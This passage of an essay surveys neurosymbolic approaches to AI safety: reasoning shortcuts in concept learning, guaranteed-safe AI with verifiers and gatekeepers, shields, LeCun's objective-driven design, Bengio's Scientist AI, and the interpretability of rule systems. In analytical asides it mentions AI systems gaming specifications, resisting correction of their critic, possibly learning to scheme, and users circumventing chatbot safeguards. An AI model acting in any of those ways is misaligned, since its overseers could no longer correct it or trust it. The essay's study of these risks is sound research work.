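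In one test, a network had to add pairs of handwritten digits. The training data covered all 100 possible pairs, and the team kept only runs that fitted the data almost perfectly. Even so, 97% of the DeepProbLog runs, 83% of the semantic loss runs and all the logic tensor network runs had learned a shortcut. None of the runs learned a shortcut when the network processed each digit separately.

Processing the digits separately was not enough when some combinations were missing from training. In another test, the network saw only 16 of the 100 pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. It could get every sum right while misreading all ten digits, using only the numbers 3, 5 and 7. For the even digits, it could read 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7, so 4 + 8 would become 7 + 5, which is also 12. A similar scheme works for the odd digits. In the team's example runs, DeepProbLog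 and logic tensor networks learned solutions that use only three digits.

The next table gives F1 scores for answers and for concepts, separated by a slash. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses cases or reports false ones. The last three rows come from a further test with only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
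|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| The same, with the digits 4 and 9 labelled | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| The same, with labels and a push to use all digits | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Three pairs, sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Three pairs, products only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
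| Three pairs, sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

In the test with 16 pairs, labelling 4 and 9 should in theory have been enough, because only the intended mapping then gives the right sums, but the labels alone helped little. The theorem describes perfect solutions, which training may never reach.

On the real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for its actions but only 39.4 for its concepts. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts whatever the real situation. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, particularly for left turns, where annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent. These results are worrying because the task is realistic and the rules guarantee a consistent action.

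### A different way of joining rules to networks

Newer methods may do better. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) writes the rules as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each rule and columns for simple statements, such as "the first image shows a 2 and the second a 3", and their negations. Each statement gets its own value from the network's output, so when a statement breaks a rule, the training signal goes directly to the output responsible.

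They tested this on the digits 0 to 4, at first with only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Only one reading of 0 and 1 fits these sums, but a network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 and still get every sum right. The matrix method read 41.1% of the test digits correctly, about the score of a model that gets 0 and 1 right and the rest wrong. Adding 0 + 2 to the training sums raised this to 68.3%, and then adding 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 raised it to 99.5%. An older system, NeurASP, reached 97.4% once 0 + 2 was added, while DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout.

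Takemura and Inoue conclude that how a system connects its rules to its network affects how well it avoids shortcuts. They may be right, but DeepProbLog's 0.2% can't be the result of a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense. Any solution that gets the four original sums right has to read 0 and 1 correctly, and once 0 + 2 is included, only the intended reading fits. DeepProbLog must have failed to fit the sums, so the comparison partly reflects how easy each system is to train.

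Another of their tests shows how a system can satisfy a rule by making its condition false. The network received labelled images of every digit except 6. It also received unlabelled sixes, each paired with the same image upside down, and a rule that if the upside-down image is a 9, the original is a 6. DeepProbLog never recognised a 6. In 93.7% of cases, it satisfied the rule by not reading the upside-down image as a 9. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the sixes, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, their recognition rates fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

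NeurASP also ties its outputs to individual statements, but it recognised no sixes, and Takemura and Inoue accept that tying outputs to statements is not enough. They tested their method only on digit tasks with simple rules, so it's too early to say whether it would help in a car.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the example with the car and the red light, three labelled images, one for each situation that requires a stop, would expose any of the 26 shortcuts, as long as the network treats similar images alike. But 21 yes/no concepts have more than two million combinations, and in the worst case a flexible network could fit every labelled combination and still be wrong about the rest. The survey by Marconato and colleagues also covers a method that needs fewer labels. It labels a few typical examples of each concept and compares new images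 with them, which works only if the network represents images of the same concept similarly. No remedy that researchers have tried on the real driving data, including these two, has removed all the shortcuts.

Training on several tasks can be very effective, as training on sums and products together shows, but the tasks have to be well chosen. Suppose a network learns from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and must also say whether the first digit is greater than the second. It can still misread 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 and get every answer right. Each extra task also needs its own correct answers, and nobody has a general method for finding tasks that remove every shortcut.

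Separate modules need no extra labels. Where they apply, Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved a guarantee for finite data in 2023. Suppose the same module reads each of *k* objects, and the rules give different answers for *k* copies of one value and *k* copies of another. Sums meet this condition, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ. As the error rate in the answers approaches zero, the error rate in the concepts is at most proportional to the *k*-th root of the answer error rate. This guarantee is weak for large *k*. With ten objects, an answer error rate of one in a million has a tenth root of about 0.25.

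The bigger difficulty is that the input has to divide neatly into objects. A picture of two digits does, but a street scene needs another program to find the pedestrians and traffic lights first, and that program makes its own mistakes.

If some shortcuts remain, a system can still flag which of its concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, to get the answers right while assigning concepts as differently as possible. One network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, while all of them label green lights the same way. Users then know they can't rely on the pedestrian and red-light concepts, and developers can focus their labelling on those two. The method doesn't remove the shortcuts, and training several networks takes more compute than training one.

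Ordinary predictors are usually overconfident about such concepts, partly because many of them treat concepts as independent. Suppose a car should stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its network, given an image of a pedestrian, can't distinguish the two concepts and assigns each a probability of 0.5. If the two are independent, the probability of neither is 0.25, so the car stops with a probability of only 0.75. Training penalises the 0.25 chance of not stopping, so the network learns to assign a high probability to one of the concepts. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids the problem with a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, taking into account those it has already filled in.

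### When people can trust the names

Because explicit rules are written down, designers can estimate the number of shortcuts before they train anything. The survey describes a program, countrss, that turns the question into a logic problem and approximately counts its solutions, although the program assumes separate modules. Another procedure checks whether a set of rules and examples leaves only the intended mapping possible. No method this precise exists for checking the values that a language model picks up from its training text.

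If the names do mean what they should, people can also follow the system's reasoning and correct its mistakes. Marra and colleagues argue that a neurosymbolic system is typically interpretable by design when its neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols and the reasoning isn't too complex. The explanation is then faithful to the symbolic part, because it consists of the steps that produced the answer. A user who sees that the car has mistaken a cyclist's rear lamp for a red light can change that one concept, and the rules will produce a new answer. Developers may also be able to train the network on the correction so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. These benefits depend on keeping the rules in the running system. A method like semantic loss, which uses them only in training, leaves no chain of reasoning to inspect.

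Such corrections are also concept labels, so they could gradually remove a reasoning shortcut. But people tend to read explanations when an answer looks wrong, and a reasoning shortcut gives right answers, so they may miss it.

Developers train concept bottleneck models from the start to predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "wing colour" for a bird, and the models compute their answers from these concepts. This ties the concepts' meanings to their names much more securely, but it requires a suitable vocabulary and many labels. One such model did well on the driving scenes, scoring 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts, although it also used some unnamed concepts of its own. Newer versions need fewer labels because pretrained language and vision models supply the concepts, but they may inherit those models' conceptual errors.

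Concept bottleneck models usually learn the final step too, instead of taking it from written rules, which creates more ways to go wrong. For example, a model might be trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, using data that never has an even digit followed by an odd one. It could learn to count odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Concept labels don't fully solve this, because a model can learn the right concepts and still combine them with the wrong rule.

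### From pedestrians to consent

Even though the rule here is written down and correct, a system's obeying it doesn't show that the system has learned the intended concept. This matters for alignment, where CoinRun raised a similar problem: the agent's behaviour in training could not show which goal it had learned.

Reinforcement learning agents can also have this problem. The survey discusses an agent that has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent can swap the two concepts without losing any reward, since they play the same role in the task. The swap shows up only when a new task requires only one of them.

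For an AI assistant, the important concepts would be more abstract. Suppose its rule is never to share someone's data without their consent, and everyone in the training cases who didn't consent also objected. The symbol "consent" could mean only that the person didn't object. The assistant would obey its rule perfectly in training, but might later share the data of people who didn't know they had been asked. Someone reading the rule would have no reason to suspect this, and the familiar word might make the system look safer than it is.

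The remedies are also harder to apply to consent than to pedestrians. People disagree about borderline cases, so the labels would be less reliable, and a conversation has no separate part that a "consent module" could take as its only input. Using the same concept in many tasks seems more promising, because each new task rules out some wrong meanings.

Pretraining may already do much of this. According to the survey, training on huge numbers of captioned images should work partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks, since a model can hardly match so many captions to images without telling colours and shapes apart. The same reasoning should apply to a word like "consent", which appears in human text in many different situations. If so, designers may need large-scale pretraining to give explicit concepts the right meanings as well as to make a system more capable.

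But pretrained models don't ground concepts perfectly either. They can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Language models that write a program to solve a problem sometimes invent symbols that don't correspond to anything in the problem, yet still get the right answer. It is not yet known whether reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense affect pretrained models, because the current theory covers only systems with a separate concept layer.

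## Building AI around explicit rules, models and proofs

A rule's words can come to mean something unintended inside a network, but several research groups still propose to build AI around explicit knowledge. They differ mainly in where they would put that knowledge: in a checker that approves each action, in rules added during training, in the objective the system plans towards, or in the labels developers give the training text. All these proposals depend on premise 2, because someone has to write down what counts as safe or harmful.

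### A model, a specification and a proof

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want a similar change for AI, where developers now judge safety mostly by testing. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

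Their design adds three parts to the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to prove that, if the world model is right, an output meets the specification, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Outputs take effect only if they pass this check.

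Suppose a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes what inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The translator can be a black box because the guarantee is about its output, so the proposal can still use models built by scaled pretraining.

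Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets (2) | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts (4) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
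| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests (1) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated harmful plan only if the world were predictable enough to model. And every safety method makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

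These are good replies, but the argument about harmful plans shows only that an accurate model could exist. That model might be another network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and checking that the system is safe in each case. This keeps the model readable but can make the system useless. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did could hardly drive through a town.

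### What proofs cover now

So far, proofs have been most successful in software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. For a library for RISC-V processors, the proof shows that certain single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

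This is a big advance in what is practical to prove, and it came from a scaled, pretrained model. People don't have to trust Claude to trust the proofs, because a separate program checks every step. Such a program also checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released in November 2026. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they care about. The RISC-V proof rules out one kind of error under stated conditions, and a library without memory errors can still do the wrong thing.

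A memory error has an exact definition, and a program's code largely determines whether one can occur. Even so, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Claims about people are much harder to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. A machine that makes DNA could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but proving that it will never make anything harmful would require a reliable model of disease.

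Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards software for related reasons. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, is funding it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

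In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon be available anyway, and that he would probably have selected no applicants. ARIA instead put the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

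Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and is focusing on cybersecurity first. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and it hopes to extend them later to areas such as power grids and clinical trials. The programme ends in late 2027.

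Nobody has yet tried a gatekeeper on a powerful general-purpose AI, so the change of plan is little evidence of whether one would work. But it is relevant to premise 4, because a programme designed to surround AI with explicit models and proofs found it more useful to have scaled AI models produce them than to develop specialised AI for the job. Ammann lists how much scaled models can contribute as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

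### Encouraging compliance and enforcing it

Developers can use a written rule to encourage good behaviour or to enforce it. To encourage it, they might train a delivery robot on

score = points for the delivery − λ × number of rules broken.

If λ is 5 and a shortcut through a crowded ward earns 10 extra points, the robot scores best by breaking the rule. A larger λ makes this rarer, but the robot still trades the rule off against speed. Marra and colleagues add that even a robot that learned to comply in training might break the rule in a new situation.

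To enforce the rule, developers can use a shield, a rule-checker between the system and the world. At each step, the system proposes an action, and the shield allows, changes or blocks it. The shield has to look ahead, because a fast car that starts braking only at a crossing will stop too late. It must block any action that leaves no safe way to continue. Developers can also use a shield during training, when a robot learning by trial and error could hurt someone.

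The guarantee depends on the shield having correct information. If a camera misses a pedestrian, or a reasoning shortcut has given "pedestrian" the wrong meaning, the shield may let the car drive on. Checking further ahead can also take far more computing power. Shields work best where the rule is about the output itself. Chiatti and colleagues describe shield layers that give zero probability to any output that breaks a constraint, such as a requirement that a language model's text follow a given grammar. This can guarantee that the model writes valid code, though not that the code is useful.

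*A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) uses rules to encourage desired behavior in a trained network, which people can question in logic. To ask about stripes, a user collects pictures with and without them. A simple classifier, called a probe, then learns to use the network's internal activity to tell the two sets apart. The probe's output becomes a symbol with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Users can combine such symbols into rules, measure how well the network satisfies them, and retrain it to satisfy them better.

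They tried this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using 150 pictures and 150 counterexamples for each concept. The rule "a striped animal of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 across 3,000 images. The network therefore classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. The researchers added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. Five rounds of retraining raised this rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94, and the quagga's zebra score fell to 0.08. The network still recognised the animal as striped and horse-like.

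Few corrections to a neural network are this quick or this easy to read. But 0.94 is a degree of satisfaction over the available images, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. The method also doesn't check whether the user's correction is true. Zoologists class the quagga as a kind of plains zebra, so the network's first answer was defensible, but retraining made it agree with the user.

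In related work on income, credit risk and reoffending, a similar method reduced unequal treatment while keeping the models about as accurate as before. The credit rule required men and women in matching risk classes to have the same predicted outcome. A system that averages over each group can satisfy this rule and still treat individuals unfairly. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez say that fairness and explanation alone cannot guarantee alignment, and they leave privacy, avoidance of harm and autonomy to later work. They address reasoning shortcuts by keeping a person in the loop who compares the network's concepts with their own. This should help if the person asks about the right concept and the probe has learned it from 150 pictures.

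Stronger assurance is possible if the rules are part of the network's structure. Tran and colleagues translate logical formulas into a network's connections. The network tends to reduce a number called its energy as it runs, and they prove that this energy is lowest exactly when the formulas are true. With many variables, though, the network has to search for a lowest-energy state. The proof also doesn't show that the formulas are the right ones.

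### Planning towards built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build rules into the objectives a system plans around. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that uses a learned world model to predict the results of possible actions, scores those results with a cost module, and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. Designers write one part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, and the system cannot change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

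LeCun later called this approach objective-driven AI and added guardrail objectives, such as one that might stop a household robot from waving its arms near people while it holds a knife. He argues that such a system would be safer than a language model because it could act only by satisfying its objectives, so no prompt could make it override a guardrail. In late 2025 he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models meant to learn largely from video and other sensor data instead of text.

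The design's guarantees depend on whether its guardrails are penalties or hard limits. If they are penalties added to the task's objective, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them, as with the delivery robot. If they are hard limits, they work like a shield inside the planner. In both cases, the world model has to predict accurately, and the designers have to anticipate hazards such as the knife.

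Steven Byrnes criticised the plan in a 2023 essay, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun hopes that designers can build in drives such as empathy, but Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write such a drive as code. He also argues that the critic may learn to reward something other than what the intrinsic cost measures. A system capable enough to understand its own design might then resist having its critic corrected.

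LeCun has compared designing objectives to making laws, which societies have long used to steer people and companies. He expects engineers to improve guardrails step by step, as they did with jet engine safety, and he sees no reason for an AI to want power unless someone builds that wish in. The engine comparison is fair for weak systems, because engineers can see and fix their failures. The comparison with laws is less reassuring, since companies exploit loopholes and laws still work partly because judges and most citizens understand their purpose. A planner that has only the written objective lacks this understanding, which is why specification gaming is so common.

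### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, wants to avoid giving the central system any objective about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced his alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting. In July 2026, his nonprofit LawZero released a detailed safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues.

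Scientist AI would still learn from large amounts of human text, but its training data would record most statements as claims someone made. If a blogger writes that a diet cures cancer, the data would record that the blogger made this claim, with the source and date. The statement "this diet cures cancer" would be a hidden variable, which may be true or false. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would be entered as facts. A network called the Predictor would learn to estimate how probable any statement is given this evidence. A second component, the Explainer, would generate intermediate statements that might support or undermine an answer, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is.

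Bengio and colleagues expect this to stop the system from taking on the goals that people express in text. The Predictor would treat a threat in a novel as evidence about what characters say, rather than as behavior to imitate. This directly addresses the concern about unwanted values in premise 1, without using less text.

Developers would also never reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about. Even choosing between versions of it by how well they perform after release is forbidden, because a version could do well by making its own predictions come true. If the system has to search the web or use tools, separate and readable code does so, and the Predictor acts as a guardrail. If *p* is the predicted probability of a specified harm when the system gives an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability when it gives none, the guardrail withholds the answer if

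ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] > α,

where α is a threshold that people set. An answer that raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would score about 2.3.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group when the network's weights are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. With the same *R* and a *C* of a billion, the upper bound would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

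Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together, and few Predictors would make them by chance. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harm or anything that depends on it. The argument about *R* is persuasive for poor Predictors, whose mistakes are scattered, but harder to assess for very good ones, which must be able to model schemers in detail. A network with that ability might need only a small change to start scheming itself, and coordinated errors would then be more common than if mistakes were random.

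A related objection is that the Predictor might learn to report what people would say instead of what is true, like the AI that learned to predict an engineer's verdicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that users can ask about the statement itself, and that a single fact usually explains many separate claims. If dozens of travellers complain of ice on a road, the simplest explanation is that there was ice. But a popular misconception can also explain thousands of similar claims, and Bengio and colleagues say experiments have to test the assumption that facts will usually be the better explanation. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, but they think it could use these to cause harm only through the sort of coordinated errors that the theorem makes unlikely.

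The safety case has other limits, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also explains for a general audience. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. The guarantee also depends on the evidence, so if the data contain no sign that a chemical is dangerous, an honest Predictor will call it safe. The paper states what relabeling the text must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

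LawZero now has the funding to try building Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). But leading models are improving so quickly that Scientist AI could arrive too late to replace them. It might still be useful as a guardrail for companies' agents, one of the uses LawZero intends.

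### Writing down what people want

Each of these designs needs a statement of what to avoid. Philosophers and computer scientists in the field of machine ethics worked on this problem long before language models. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call an approach top-down if designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and turn it into a program. They found serious problems with each option they considered. A machine that maximises welfare would have to work out the consequences of its actions with no natural stopping point. Rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics can conflict or be too vague to apply. Wallach and Allen concluded that designers would probably have to combine principles with learning from experience.

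MedEthEx, a 2006 program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, shows what explicit rules can do in a narrow area. It advises a health worker whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It derived a rule from a few cases with agreed answers. The rule is that the worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the decision is not fully autonomous and would either cause harm or give up a large benefit. Anyone can read this rule and argue with it. But before the program can apply it, someone has to rate how much each option respects the patient's autonomy, prevents harm and does good, and those ratings involve most of the moral judgement.

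Dalrymple and colleagues run into the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could use an easier measure, such as the number of injuries users report, but a system strongly optimized to lower this number might do so by discouraging reports.

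AI companies instead write down what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

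This is nearly the opposite of making a specification more formal. A word like "care" is useful in such a document only because a pretrained model has already learned a lot about how people use it. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, a text that a black-box AI interprets is only at level 2 of 7, because nobody can prove that the AI interprets it as intended. Scientist AI's guardrail seems to have the same weakness, because a neural network would interpret the description of each harm. Scientist AI's developers hope to make that network honest, but they don't plan to define harm in logic.

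Formal rules and written principles fail in different ways. A formal rule covers only the cases it specifies, so it may miss one that any reader would have recognised. A written principle can cover cases its writers never imagined, but a model may misread it or fail to act on it. A formal rule is clearly better for preventing memory errors or enforcing a list of banned DNA sequences, but it is hard to imagine one that would beat a good paragraph of guidance on advising someone who is grieving.

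Advocates of formal specifications reply that designers don't have to define everything. A car maker can require a car to avoid collisions without formally defining what a pedestrian looks like. Designers can also choose a cautious rule that blocks some harmless actions, as long as it blocks every dangerous one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should optimise, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to theirs. That is less true of the Model Spec, though training a model to follow it still requires some way to score the model's answers.

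Explicit rules are also open to public debate. If the acceptable level of risk is written down, regulators and citizens can challenge it, and a proof can reassure parties who don't trust each other. But people have to agree on the rules first, and that takes work even in a narrow field. In one Safeguarded AI project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build its models and find good uses for them. Ammann's thesis treats combining the preferences of different groups as an unsolved research problem.

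AI may reduce this work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different results. People could then decide which result they prefer without having to foresee every case. Finding the cases people care about would require a lot of knowledge about people, and the AI systems with the most such knowledge are currently those trained on vast amounts of human text.

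## How readable large symbolic systems are

Regulators and citizens can debate a single written rule, but to control an AI system they also have to work out what it will do when thousands of rules apply at once. Premise 3 holds that building a system on explicit knowledge improves its inspectability, meaning how far people can use its internals or written reasoning to find out what it will do and why.

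There are several ways to understand how a system reaches a decision, and a system may allow one but not another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, rule or number in it has a meaning that people can put into words. Post-hoc explanations come after a decision and can be useful without showing how the system made it. People's accounts of their own choices are post-hoc explanations, since nobody can read the brain that made those choices.

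For very large symbolic systems, being machine-checkable is as important as being readable. A system is machine-checkable if a computer program can establish whether it has a stated property, even if no person could read all of it.

### Why size matters more than symbols

Suppose an email assistant uses a small decision tree to choose between sending a message and asking its user first. If the recipient works at the same company, the assistant sends the message. If the recipient is an outsider, it asks for approval only when the message promises money. Anyone can follow this tree and see that the assistant will never promise an outsider money without approval.

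Now suppose the assistant has 10,000 rules, each as plain as these. At ten seconds per rule, reading them takes about 28 hours. Reading Cyc's 25 million statements at the same speed would take one person about 35 years of full-time work. The 10,000 rules also form about 50 million pairs, and in any pair one rule might affect what the other does. Such a system is still decomposable, because each rule makes sense by itself, but it is no longer simulatable.

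Lipton denies that rule-based systems, decision trees or linear models are inherently readable. He thinks a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed to follow one prediction. A tree that asks 20 yes/no questions on every path has more than a million paths. A person can follow any one of them in 20 steps but will never look at most of them, and an unfamiliar situation may well lead down a path nobody has examined. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

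*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) reports a similar result for a neural network made entirely of logic gates. Each unit takes two yes/no inputs, and training assigns it one of 16 possible gates, such as "and" or "or". On census data, the network was 84.8% accurate, compared with 84.9% for an ordinary neural network. Anyone can say what each gate does, but Chen concludes that such networks become less interpretable as they grow.

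Part of a system can be easy to read and still mislead. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu. Its weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who saw only a positive weight could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tries to compare models more exactly by working out how long a computer needs to answer some questions people might ask about a decision. It compares decision trees, neural networks and linear models, all with yes/no inputs. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold.

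| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| If only some facts are known, in how many of the possible cases is the answer yes? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

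"Quick" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none can be.

The email assistant illustrates these questions. It holds back a message only if the message promises money, goes to an outsider and has not been approved. If it holds a message back, changing any one of those three facts would let the message through. If the recipient is a colleague, the assistant sends the message whatever the other two facts are. If we know only that the recipient is an outsider, the other two facts can combine in four ways, and the assistant sends the message in three of them.

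For a linear model, a computer can find the smallest change that would alter the answer by ranking the facts by how strongly they support the current answer, then reversing them from the top until the answer changes. This doesn't work for a neural network, where the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Under some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6.

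These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to inspect than neural networks, but they are weaker evidence about symbolic systems in general. Part of the proof shows that a neural network can imitate any logical formula. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) from two yes/no inputs outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as an "and". Networks are therefore hard to analyse partly because logical formulas are. A large rule base whose rules combine freely is more like a formula than a tree, and is similarly hard to analyse.

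The comparison also measures time relative to model size, and a readable model may need to be much bigger. Suppose a committee approves a project if at least 11 of 21 conditions hold. A linear model needs 21 equal weights and a threshold, while a decision tree that gives the same answers needs 705,432 leaves. A computer can still search that tree quickly for its size, but reading it would be impractical for a person.

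Barceló and colleagues describe the worst case, which may be rare in practice, and do not claim to have measured human understanding. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested understanding more directly by asking whether explanations helped people predict what a model would do. Of five methods, one clearly helped with tables of data, another helped people predict how a changed input would affect the answer, and the other three showed no clear benefit. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them, so people's sense that they understand a system is poor evidence that they can predict what it will do.

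### MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

Explicit reasoning worked well on a small scale in MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s. MYCIN used about 500 rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Doctors could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply when it asked for a fact about a patient, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

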